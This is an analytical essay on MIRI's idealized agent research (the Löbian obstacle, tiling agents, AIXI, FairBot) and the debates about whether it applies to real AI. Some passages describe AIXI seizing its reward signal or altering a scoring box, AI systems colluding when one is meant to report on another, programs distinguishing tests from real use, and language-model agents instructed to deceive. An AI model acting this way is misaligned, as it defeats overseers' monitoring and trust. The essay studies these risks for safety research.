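An agent reasoning about its own choices also needs an account of what "if" means. When two copies of a deterministic program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect, each should reason that if it cooperates, the other will too, and likewise if it defects. But the program has only one possible output, so one of these suppositions is logically impossible. To compare them, the program needs probabilities for both "the function I am computing outputs 'cooperate'" and its opposite, even though one contradicts arithmetic.

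Existing theories of prediction don't supply these probabilities. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that considers every program as a possible explanation of the data and favours short ones. It can predict any pattern that a computer could produce, but Soares pointed out that it fails if the data are the truth values of mathematical sentences. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction, and the method treats them as independent. Even if it gave each one a probability of 99%, the probability that the first hundred all hold would be 37%, and for the first thousand it would be about 1 in 23,000. The probability that all of them hold is zero, and a reasoner can't learn from an assumption to which it gives zero probability.

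Yudkowsky had a more practical reason for using first-order logic in the tiling paper. Logicians had already worked out how a theory can describe its own proofs, and without that technique nobody could ask precisely whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons the same way.

Jacob Steinhardt objected in the comments on the 2013 post that mathematical logic "somewhat clouds the issues". He expected any practical form of probabilistic reasoning to work locally, and thought this would avoid most of the problems of self-reference. In a formal theory, one bad principle can make every statement provable, as happens when designers add the bridge to T. A reasoner that adjusts a few related beliefs at a time might still be right about rainfall even if it is badly wrong about its own reliability. If Steinhardt was right, some of the difficulties that MIRI studied came from its use of logic.

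A complexity theorist in the discussion replied that AIs would probably rarely prove interesting statements in their ordinary thinking, but that logic was by far the most expressive language available for describing thought formally. That justifies starting with logic but not staying with it. Soares wrote in 2016 that MIRI would gladly use better tools as they appeared. Logical induction suggests he meant it, since it still uses logical sentences but bases belief on prices instead of proof. It also partly supports Steinhardt, because self-trust became easier once MIRI's researchers stopped demanding proof.

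### Problems that more computing power would not solve

The tiling agent has unlimited time to search for proofs, and Soares defended this sort of idealization in *MIRI's Approach*. MIRI picked problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if they had an enormous computer and a very simple goal. It then kept those that mathematicians could work on immediately, that other researchers were likely to neglect, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

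Soares's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move necessarily follows from another. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly. It would trace every possible continuation to the end of the game, label each final position as won, lost or drawn, and work backwards to label the earlier positions. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and otherwise it is drawn.

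No computer could finish this calculation. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion almost half a century later, searched only part of the tree and estimated the value of the positions where it stopped. But someone with only Poe's understanding could not have started to write Deep Blue. Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in 2013, arguing that people who can't say how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power must be confused about the game, though he admitted that self-modifying AI might not be analogous.

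The chess comparison is a good argument for studying idealized problems, but it also encourages the misreading. Deep Blue was a cut-down version of Shannon's procedure, so by analogy a real AI would be a tiling agent with a shorter search for proofs. That is close to the third reading that Yudkowsky rejected. Soares's other main comparison, with probability theory, fits MIRI's denials better. Philosophers and mathematicians fell into paradoxes about uncertainty for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov and others put the theory on firm foundations. Engineers now use it to analyse many kinds of programs, few of which do exact Bayesian calculations.

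AIXI, a theoretical agent invented by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does for reinforcement learning roughly what Shannon's procedure did for chess. It treats every program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, given the weights of the programs that remain. No computer can run AIXI, but Soares reports that DeepMind's founders counted Shane Legg's thesis, which built on this theory, among four signs that it was time to work on general AI.

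*MIRI's Approach* illustrates what this kind of solution can and can't do with an indestructible box that presents pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A version of AIXI with a limit on the length of its hypotheses would become very good at answering. In that sense, people already knew in 2015 how to solve computer vision by brute force. If the box were breakable, however, the highest-scoring plan would probably be to open it and alter it to always give full marks.

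The diamond-making program is harder because it has no score to maximize. Its goal is about carbon atoms in the world, whereas AIXI's hypotheses are programs that it can use to predict its sensor readings but cannot inspect to count atoms. The designers could have someone press a reward button whenever the machine made diamond, but the machine would then pursue button presses. Soares concluded that a computer the size of Jupiter would not help, because nobody would know what program to run on it.

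Jacob Cannell, commenting on the post, thought unlimited computing could make a problem harder. Designers are then tempted to model the world far into the future, where the possibilities multiply exponentially, and to define what is valuable in all of them. Children instead start with a small model and simple values and extend both together. He compared AI to computer graphics, where programmers combine many special-case approximations without trying to prove that a new technique is better than an old one.

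Soares answered that designers can always leave extra computing power unused, and that MIRI was not looking for exact solutions. The builders of expert systems might also have said that an uncertain world allows only ad hoc rules. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, a general theory of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, which made many of those rules unnecessary. Cannell replied that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In computer vision, speech recognition and most other areas, expert systems had remained in use until neural networks replaced them.

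Kaj Sotala put the objection more carefully in the same discussion of *MIRI's Approach*. He argued that assuming extra computing power could direct attention to "wrong parts of the search space", even though the power itself might not make a problem literally harder. With unlimited power, an AI can replace all its rough models with a single one that follows every particle. If the AI is meant to make diamonds and this one true model turns out to contain no carbon atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. Real systems can't have this problem, because they have to switch between rough and detailed models and never have one true model. They need a way to match a pattern of particles in the detailed model with the concept "carbon" in the rough one, and to keep the goal attached to that concept. Sotala expected ordinary AI research to solve this, since any general AI would need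 it.

Sotala's version is better because it describes a difficulty that real systems could have. But it still concerns how to preserve a goal while the concepts behind it change, so the idealized problem led to a real one. Ordinary research also may not solve all of it. Any capable AI must connect its models with each other, but an AI can be highly capable without keeping the goal its designers intended.

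Another commenter raised a related objection to the tiling agent, arguing that the assumption of unlimited computing power may itself create paradoxes that finite agents would escape, because if two agents both have unlimited computing power, neither has enough to predict everything the other might do. That is true of some paradoxes but not of Löb's theorem, since the mathematician Andrew Critch proved a version of it in 2016 for agents that can search only proofs of limited length.

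In the exchange with Cannell, Soares made a remark that has become a fair test of the whole approach. Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how a general AI builds its picture of the world, and strongly expected an explanation of the method. Soares wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say they didn't know, because it was "just a big neural net". The engineers who build today's language models would have to give an answer much closer to the second. People evidently can build powerful systems without knowing how to solve the same problem in principle, so the chess comparison is a poor guide to what they can build. MIRI was mainly concerned with whether such systems would be safe, and chess offers little evidence about that, because Shannon's procedure is a method for winning and doesn't cover how to control the player.

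### Learning from where a model fails

Yudkowsky gave a third reason, which depends on the model being wrong in a precise way. The parent agent's guarantee about its successor relies on proof, and new information cannot overturn a proof the way it can change a probability. The agent in charge of the dam might think opening a gate tomorrow is 99% likely to be safe, but an overnight flood report could cut that to 20%, and the successor should then leave the gate shut.

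Replacing proof with probability therefore breaks one specific step of the argument, so anyone who wants a probabilistic tiling agent knows what to repair. If researchers had discussed the problem only in words, they might have suspected that something would go wrong without knowing where. Yudkowsky thought that being able to name the step put them well ahead of people who were "staring dumbly at the problem".

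Yudkowsky valued AIXI because once Hutter had written it down, critics could state exactly what was wrong with it. AIXI does not treat its own hardware as part of the world, so it might let an anvil fall on that hardware. It would try to seize control of its reward signal, and its goals can refer only to what its sensors report. Yudkowsky wrote that a list of five important properties the tiling design lacks would be significant progress, and that he intended the paper to lead to such results. This suggests he did not mean the design as a blueprint.

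Soares included with the comments an email, written before the 2016 review, in which Yudkowsky described how he expected such work to reach real systems. His example is an AI's off switch. People first joke that holding the switch might be dangerous, then recognize the open problem of making an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses it. They next solve the problem for an AI with unlimited computing power and, "much later", find a solution that works with whatever machine-learning techniques are then in use. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had made a first proposal for this kind of indifference. It failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as progress because anyone who knows about the failure will avoid repeating it. He expected the simple ideas in MIRI's solutions to be useful in real AIs, but not the complicated parts.

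Sinick's main objection was that there were too many possible models of AI. To show that the tiling work mattered, MIRI would have to argue that its model was not just one of, say, 10¹⁰ about equally likely models. Sinick's best guess was that the first general AI would resemble a human mind, with many specialized modules and no mathematically defined goal. He compared the problem to building the first bridges, when builders faced trillions of possible designs and narrowed them down by experiment. If a material proved too weak for any bridge, they could rule out every design that used it. Sinick thought AI safety researchers should wait until experiments had narrowed down the possible models of AI in the same way.

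Yudkowsky replied that by this reasoning no AI research in the previous sixty years could have been useful. He argued that programs differ but ideas carry over from one to another, and that research is not like guessing a single password out of 10¹⁰. He would even have welcomed a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping all its prices tied to a fixed set of basic values, because that would be a new way to think about preserving goals.

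The number of possible kinds of AI matters less than this exchange suggests. If there are N equally likely kinds and a result applies to k of them, its chance of being relevant is k/N. Sinick's conclusion follows if k is 1. But if the result depends only on a feature that 5% of the possible AIs share, the chance is 5%, whether N is 100 or 10¹⁰. Sinick's example of the weak material is a finding with a large k, and so is Löb's theorem, since it applies to every theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. Sinick and Yudkowsky needed to settle how many plausible AIs have the features that each of MIRI's results requires. Yudkowsky gave general reasons to expect ideas to carry over but did not estimate how far these particular ones would.

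Sinick also asked for a promising research programme in general AI to which the model was relevant, which amounts to stating the dependence claim as a demand. Yudkowsky could not satisfy Sinick, because Sinick doubted that AI research had yet produced any programme with a reasonable chance of success. In the end they agreed on a summary of their disagreement. Sinick thought other ways of reducing the risk were better than MIRI's research, but did not think the research was worthless.

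Some of MIRI's supporters made the misreading easier. One told Sinick that people must understand reasoning before they can build something that reasons well, that this currently meant understanding logic and its extensions, and that there was "no viable alternate path". Sinick asked why anyone would think it viable to create an AI based on a formal system. That question was about what people would build, whereas the supporter had been talking about what they need to understand, but it was a natural question after such a sweeping defence of logic.

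### Four purposes

People who defend this research want different things from it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four purposes for it.

Researchers call their most modest justification incidental utility, meaning that the research helps with some safety questions, whether or not it deserves priority over other work. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these discussions, has defended decision theory for this reason, as a way to understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail.

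The second explanation is deconfusion, MIRI's name for replacing muddled ideas about minds and agents with clear ones. Deconfusion may help even if it never produces an exact theory. Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger and Demski have argued for it. Its defenders compare building safe AI without this understanding to aiming a rocket at the Moon without calculus.

The other two purposes require an exact theory of rational agency. For precise specification, the theory must let people build at least one advanced AI that they can understand and predict well enough to be satisfied with it. For prediction, the theory must let people understand and predict every AI system that well, including neural networks that nobody can interpret. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had argued for prediction, but the AI safety researcher John Wentworth was working towards it.

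Precise specification comes closest to a blueprint, because its aim is a theory that people could use to build an AI. Rice and Manheim quote Demski's expectation that people will eventually be able to "build agents from the ground up", though he did not necessarily say he was working on this himself. They also quote Yudkowsky's 2006 remark that success in AI would take enough mastery of rationality to build a working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands. The toothpicks suggest he cared about the principles and not the material. Even for someone with this aim, the blueprint would be the eventual result of the research, and the tiling agent would be an exercise along the way.

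Prediction is the purpose furthest from the misreading, since a theory that covered only logical systems would be useless for it. Deconfusion is compatible with any method of building AI. It is also the purpose that best fits two of MIRI's reasons: the need for a language to describe programs and the search for the exact point where a model fails. The argument from unlimited computing power could support either deconfusion or precise specification, depending on whether one is thinking of probability theory or chess.

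Critics raise a different objection to each purpose. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks deconfusion won't help much because there are too many steps between a vague theory and a working system. A chain of reasoning with five steps, each 80% likely to hold, would hold only about a third of the time. Shah objects to precise specification because he doubts that theories of rationality can ever be exact enough to support other theories built on them. Paul Christiano, who worked on the tiling paper at a MIRI workshop, expects the details of good reasoning to be messy.

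Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy had a more empirical objection. He wrote in 2017 that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are exact theories very close to MIRI's research, and that neither seemed to have been applicable to real AI systems. The story about DeepMind's founders only partly answers this objection. Legg's thesis may have helped convince them that it was time to start, but they went on to build something else.

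## How the misreading distorts judgments of the work

Dewey's objection stands even if everyone agrees that MIRI's models are not designs for AI. Many other judgments of the work, favourable and unfavourable, depend on mistaking the models for designs or on overcorrecting for that mistake.

### Dismissing a result because today's AI is neural

In 2025 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that alignment theory start again from "a fresh sheet of paper", because most of its ideas date from before deep learning became popular. The commenter had seen little discussion of why the older ideas should still apply. Someone else agreed and added that the technical details of Yudkowsky's alignment problems have basically no bearing on deep learning.

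It is reasonable to ask why the older ideas should still apply, but the answer depends on the problem, and the person who agreed did not name one. For example, the Löbian obstacle is the same whether a proof-based agent is hand-written or neural. A method that required programmers to read an AI's goals directly from its code would apply much less well to a neural agent. Collier was more specific, noting in the review that current systems are trained on human writing, which might change MIRI's conclusions.

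### Grading a model as engineering

One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers in 2016 complained that algorithms like the one in *Inductive Coherence*, which work through all possible proofs, take exponential time, so the search would grow unmanageably large before it produced any reasonable probabilities. This would be a fatal flaw in a piece of engineering. If the work doubles with every extra symbol, a proof of 100 symbols takes about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years.

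Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that it had started from ideals such as Solomonoff induction and was working inwards. No program can carry out Solomonoff induction, however long it runs, but an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time eventually finishes, so Soares considered the result progress.

This answers the complaint about speed, but one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had a better objection, which addressed what the theorem states and did not mistake it for a product. The paper's guarantee concerns what a reasoner will eventually believe, so it allows a system with limited computing power to be certain of something it has not proved, provided more computing would correct the error. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave research on Q-learning as an example of work that helps with this. Q-learning,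 a popular method of reinforcement learning, systematically overestimates how good situations are, and researchers found a corrected version that also improved the performance of neural networks. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but thought that machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI's help.

Engineering standards do suit some of MIRI's work. A reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL paper pointed out that they had not tried their extension on any program that updates itself, and apparently had not built a proof checker inside HOL that could run. Soares agreed and said the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL needed repairs.

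### Treating a theorem as a guarantee or a barrier

People who took "provably Friendly" to mean completely safe overlooked the assumptions behind any proof. A theorem that assumes an agent has true axioms and perfect hardware does not apply to an agent with a false axiom or a faulty memory chip.

The opposite mistake is to treat a theorem about ideal agents as a limit on real ones. Suppose a company told a regulator that self-improving AI is no concern because Löb's theorem shows that no agent can trust an improved version of itself. That argument would fail because the Darwin Gödel Machine already rewrites its own code without proving anything.

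In 2013 Steinhardt suspected MIRI of a similar mistake. He pointed out that people routinely prove facts about programs, although no method can settle such questions for every program. Fallenstein answered that the Löbian obstacle had nothing to do with that limit. Steinhardt's point was correct, but it did not apply to MIRI's argument.

### Answering every criticism with "it is only a toy model"

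Defenders of the research can also make mistakes, and Soares came close to making one in the 2016 comments. An adviser had suggested getting around the Löbian obstacle easily by starting the agent high enough on a ladder of theories to allow for all the successors it would need. Soares replied that MIRI had no such agents it wanted to run, and that the ladder treated a symptom that MIRI was studying for insight into "the underlying ailment". When asked, in effect, why this symptom deserved attention, Soares appealed to mathematical intuition and admitted that such intuitions are very hard to convey.

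The adviser also suggested a modular agent, which would improve one part at a time while the parts kept certain weak properties. Soares answered this suggestion more usefully, saying that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it did not help.

If objections to a model don't count because the model is unrealistic, and solutions don't count because they solve only the model, then nothing can show that the research is failing. A toy model is useful when it isolates a difficulty that real systems share, so its defenders need to explain what that difficulty is. Soares did hope that outsiders could eventually judge MIRI's intuitions by its successes and failures at solving problems.

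### A test of shared assumptions

A better way to judge a theorem is to list the assumptions its proof uses and ask which of them a real system shares. The Löbian obstacle needs four:

1. The agent approves a successor only if it can prove, in a fixed theory T, that doing so meets its goal.
2. T includes ordinary arithmetic, so it can describe its own proofs.
3. The successor acts on proofs in the same theory.
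4. The agent cannot work out the successor's actions in advance, so it has to reason about them in general terms.

None of the theorem's four conditions requires hand-written rules or anything else about what the agent is made of. If a system does not meet all four, the theorem does not apply to it. A similar problem might still arise, but showing that would take a separate argument.

### Reasoners that use probabilities

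An agent that acts on probabilities does not satisfy the first assumption. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The likely reason is that one step in the theorem's derivation combines a proof of X → Y with a proof of X to get a proof of Y, with no loss of certainty. This step fails if "T proves" is replaced with "the agent is at least 99% sure", because an agent can be 99% sure of X → Y and 99% sure of X but only 98% sure of Y.

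One of the 2016 advisers thought these difficulties were probably "non-issues" for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence humans use. The adviser also wrote that anyone who found the answer obvious had probably not engaged seriously with the other side. Soares agreed with most of this. He remarked that humans more or less trust themselves most of the time, and he wanted to turn that intuition into a theory.

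Another adviser expected real agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helped, and doubted that a problem in the foundations of logic would affect them. Soares replied that if heuristics approximate something that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either, and added that "Diagonalization isn't specific to logic-based systems". Diagonalization means building a case that refers to the reasoner and contradicts it. For example, given any program that predicts whether other programs will print "yes" or "no", someone can write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then prints the opposite of the prediction. The predictor will be wrong about that program, even if the predictor is a neural network.

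That settles whether self-reference can defeat systems that don't use logic, but not whether the damage is serious, since a predictor may fail on one contrived program and still be right about everything people want to know. Soares's claim about approximations is also doubtful, because a reasoner may avoid a paradox by being less exact. Logical induction, for example, handles self-reference partly by requiring traders to respond smoothly to prices.

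### Humans and Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano made the fullest case against the obstacle's importance in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the reference site Arbital. He asks the reader to imagine an AI that shares human values, estimates any quantity as well as people do, and is considering whether to create a successor. The AI can estimate how much good the successor would do as it would any other quantity, and by assumption its estimate will not be predictably too high or too low. It therefore needs no special theorem about trust. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can leave it to such an AI.

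He points out that humans have no axiom declaring their own beliefs true. They trust themselves as far as experience supports it, much as they trust a wise colleague. The colleague's opinion is evidence, but new facts can outweigh it. If he learned that he gave some claim a probability of 49% and also that the claim was true, he would start believing it.

Christiano also disputes the need for extreme confidence in each change. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had worried about millions or billions of rewrites, but Christiano counts only improvements large enough to matter. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then it has made its earlier work obsolete, so he thinks people should talk about "tens" of changes at most. With 50 changes, a risk of one in 5,000 per change leaves a 99% chance of no failure. Engineers could be 95% sure that the risk is that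 low after about 15,000 trials without a failure, compared with 300 billion for Fallenstein's figure. A ladder of 50 theories would also be long enough, which makes the adviser's suggestion look better than Soares allowed.

The trials would still have to resemble the real case. Christiano suggests having older versions of a system monitor their successors. He also thinks dangerous bugs are rare, because such a bug must subtly change the program's aims while leaving it working almost exactly as intended. These are guesses about engineering, and they may be wrong for a successor that is much more capable than its overseer. His argument also starts with an AI that already shares human values, which is most of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

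In the 2013 exchange, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine being a software copy of his own brain that rewrites itself billions of times to become superintelligent while keeping his values. Fallenstein expected careful human judgment to be inadequate, so that the copy would lose its values, stop working, or realize the danger and avoid making most of the changes. Humans do show that self-trust is possible without proof. But they have learned to trust brains that change slowly and that nobody has redesigned, so their experience is weak evidence about a mind that redesigns itself.

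### Language-model agents

Language-model agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine don't satisfy the first assumption either, because they rely on tests instead of proofs. The Löbian obstacle therefore gives no reason to think that such an agent will refuse to change itself or that its changes are safe.

Developers could bring the obstacle back by letting an agent replace itself only if Lean accepts a proof that the new agent will always meet some specification, and having the new agent use the same rule and axioms to approve its own successor. All four assumptions would then hold, even though a neural network writes the proofs. The developers could avoid the problem by keeping the checker out of the agent's control and letting only the language model change. The checker would examine every model's proposals in the same way, so nobody would have to trust the new model's reasoning.

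### Tiling without proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski et al., 2025) drops the requirement of proof and examines when an agent that maximizes expected utility would choose not to modify its future self. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first does not prefer to modify the second when it has the chance.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act before it learned its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Since it already acts as if it had made the commitments it would have wanted, it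 should have no reason to restrict its future choices.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy, which gives an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it. Both have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

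The proof is short because its agent settles everything in advance and so never has to trust its later decisions, which violates the Vingean principle. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press either a green or a red button on two occasions, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds sure that it presses red on the other occasion, it does better to press red on this one too, and it misses the $10.

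Demski and colleagues assume that no such traps exist and then argue roughly as follows. Let m be an action that forces the agent to respond with b if it later observes o.

1. By fairness, m is worth exactly as much as pretending to do m and then choosing b freely at o.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action now, without self-modification, and a response at o.
3. The agent expects its own later choice at o to be part of such a combination.
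4. So some action without self-modification is worth at least as much as m.

This result respects the Vingean principle because the agent needs to know only how it will choose at o, not what it will choose. The third step, however, requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it almost breaks the principle. They also allow each self-modification to change only one response. Because the agent only lacks a strict preference for modifying itself, it might still do so when it is indifferent.

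They call these results sketches, far from practical advice. But the results show that researchers can study self-trust without a theorem prover in the model. Demski has since lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results look strong enough, though he still thinks reasoning like Löb's may matter for cooperation between agents.

### FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

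The prediction can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither owner gains by switching to another program. But adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

*FairBot* is more flexible. It appeared in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), whose authors include Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff and Yudkowsky. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so it is natural to expect both searches to fail. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument is then:

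1. If T proves P, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. T can establish this by examining FairBot's code, so T proves □P → P.
2. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
3. Each FairBot finds a proof of P and cooperates.

Löb's theorem blocks the tiling agent but makes FairBot cooperate. The tiling agent needs the implication "if T proves X, then X" for statements that it cannot list in advance. If T proved this implication for all of them, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the statements themselves, including any false ones. FairBot needs the implication only for P, where its own code guarantees it. FairBot also can't be exploited if T proves only true statements, because T then contains no proof that a defector will cooperate.

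FairBot's original search has no limit, so no computer could finish it. Critch (2016) studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs do against each other, and all of them at first guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

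Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose T proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, p(k) is the statement that two copies with budget k cooperate, and f(k) is k. This f grows fast enough because k affects the length of the self-referring proof mainly through the space needed to write k down, which is roughly the logarithm of k. For example, writing a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ characters in binary takes only about 330 digits.

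The result extends to two programs with quite different code, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will, and that its proof-search budget grows with the length of the other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since checked this kind of cooperation in Lean, using a fully specified proof system.

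They also settled what happens when FairBot, which they call DupocBot, meets CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so one program must cooperate and the other must defect. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

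Someone who mistook FairBot for a product would object, correctly, that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch limits the length of proofs, not the time needed to find them. The test of shared assumptions leads to a more useful question, whether real programs can see enough of each other. Duclaux and colleagues show that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes, the only stable outcomes without randomization are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect. Black-box testing has this weakness if a program can tell a test from the real interaction.

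Cooperation may also be unwelcome. If one AI is meant to report another's misbehaviour, cooperation between them is collusion against the people who rely on the report. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency between programs led to more cooperation, so developers may want to limit what AI systems can learn about each other.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

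In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can play games of this kind. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with class names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

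They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that received their opponent's code. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds, and after each stage the model could study the opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. In an evolutionary simulation based on the scores, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could take over a population in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximizers won.

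The programs examined their opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they drifted towards simple strategies that repay cooperation with cooperation. Such strategies work because the game is repeated, whereas FairBot cooperates in a single round. The programs did not use formal proof, so the experiment tests whether models can benefit from reading code and does not involve Löb's theorem.

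*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced programs with short texts in ordinary English. One player may share 60 units equally or take them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the first strategy implies. Glass ran all 81 pairings of nine strategies with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 pairings, and Claude Fable 5 on 78.

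The winner was Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge's disposition rather than the strategy. FairBot also cooperates with itself, but its cooperation follows from its code, because Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of cooperation.

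Glass also recalls a 2013 tournament in which ordinary programs received each other's code. Attempts to analyze the code went so badly that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Language models now read strategies far better than that, but this skill does not provide the guarantee in Critch's theorem.

### Dewey's assessment

Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety when he wrote his assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He understood the research as an attempt to describe good reasoning completely and in principle, leaving efficiency aside. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, and that some mistakes in an AI's design could be catastrophic, but he doubted whether MIRI's descriptions would help.

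He gave roughly a 25% chance that the work would apply to advanced AI. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Any practical version would need approximations, which might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. A correct description can also be useless. A neural network that predicts its next input may approximate Solomonoff induction, but knowing this may not help anyone see how the network could fail.

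Dewey also counted it against the research that few AI researchers had become strong advocates for it, although several had taken up other problems MIRI had raised. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities had put them off. He thought this had happened with philosophers, who had shown less interest in MIRI's decision theory than it deserved. But the reviewers of 2016 had mostly described the papers accurately, and he had discussed the work at length with Open Philanthropy's advisers, so he did not think style explained their scepticism. Given these doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build safe AI if they did little other safety research.

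He then compared it with an alternative, training AI to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, and thought there was about a 75% chance that the alternative was more promising. Drawing on Christiano, he argued that such an AI would not need to imitate human judgment perfectly, because even a vague grasp of what people want is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed, and an AI that asks when it is unsure can correct smaller errors. He expected that if gaps in theory mattered, some of the resulting failures would appear in weaker systems, early enough for researchers to notice. Because of this alternative, he lowered his estimate for MIRI's research to around 10%.

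Soares replied that the dangerous mistakes might be ones that look small early in the design. The C programming language, developed in the early 1970s, marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this choice was still causing security flaws decades later. The example shows that early design choices can cause lasting problems, but it doesn't show that MIRI's theory would reveal which ones.

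Dewey's reasons don't depend on anyone at MIRI having expected or wanted logic-based AI. He also thought 1% was too low a probability that MIRI's researchers were closer to the truth than he was. He favoured funding some of the research even if it had only a 10% chance of helping significantly, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.
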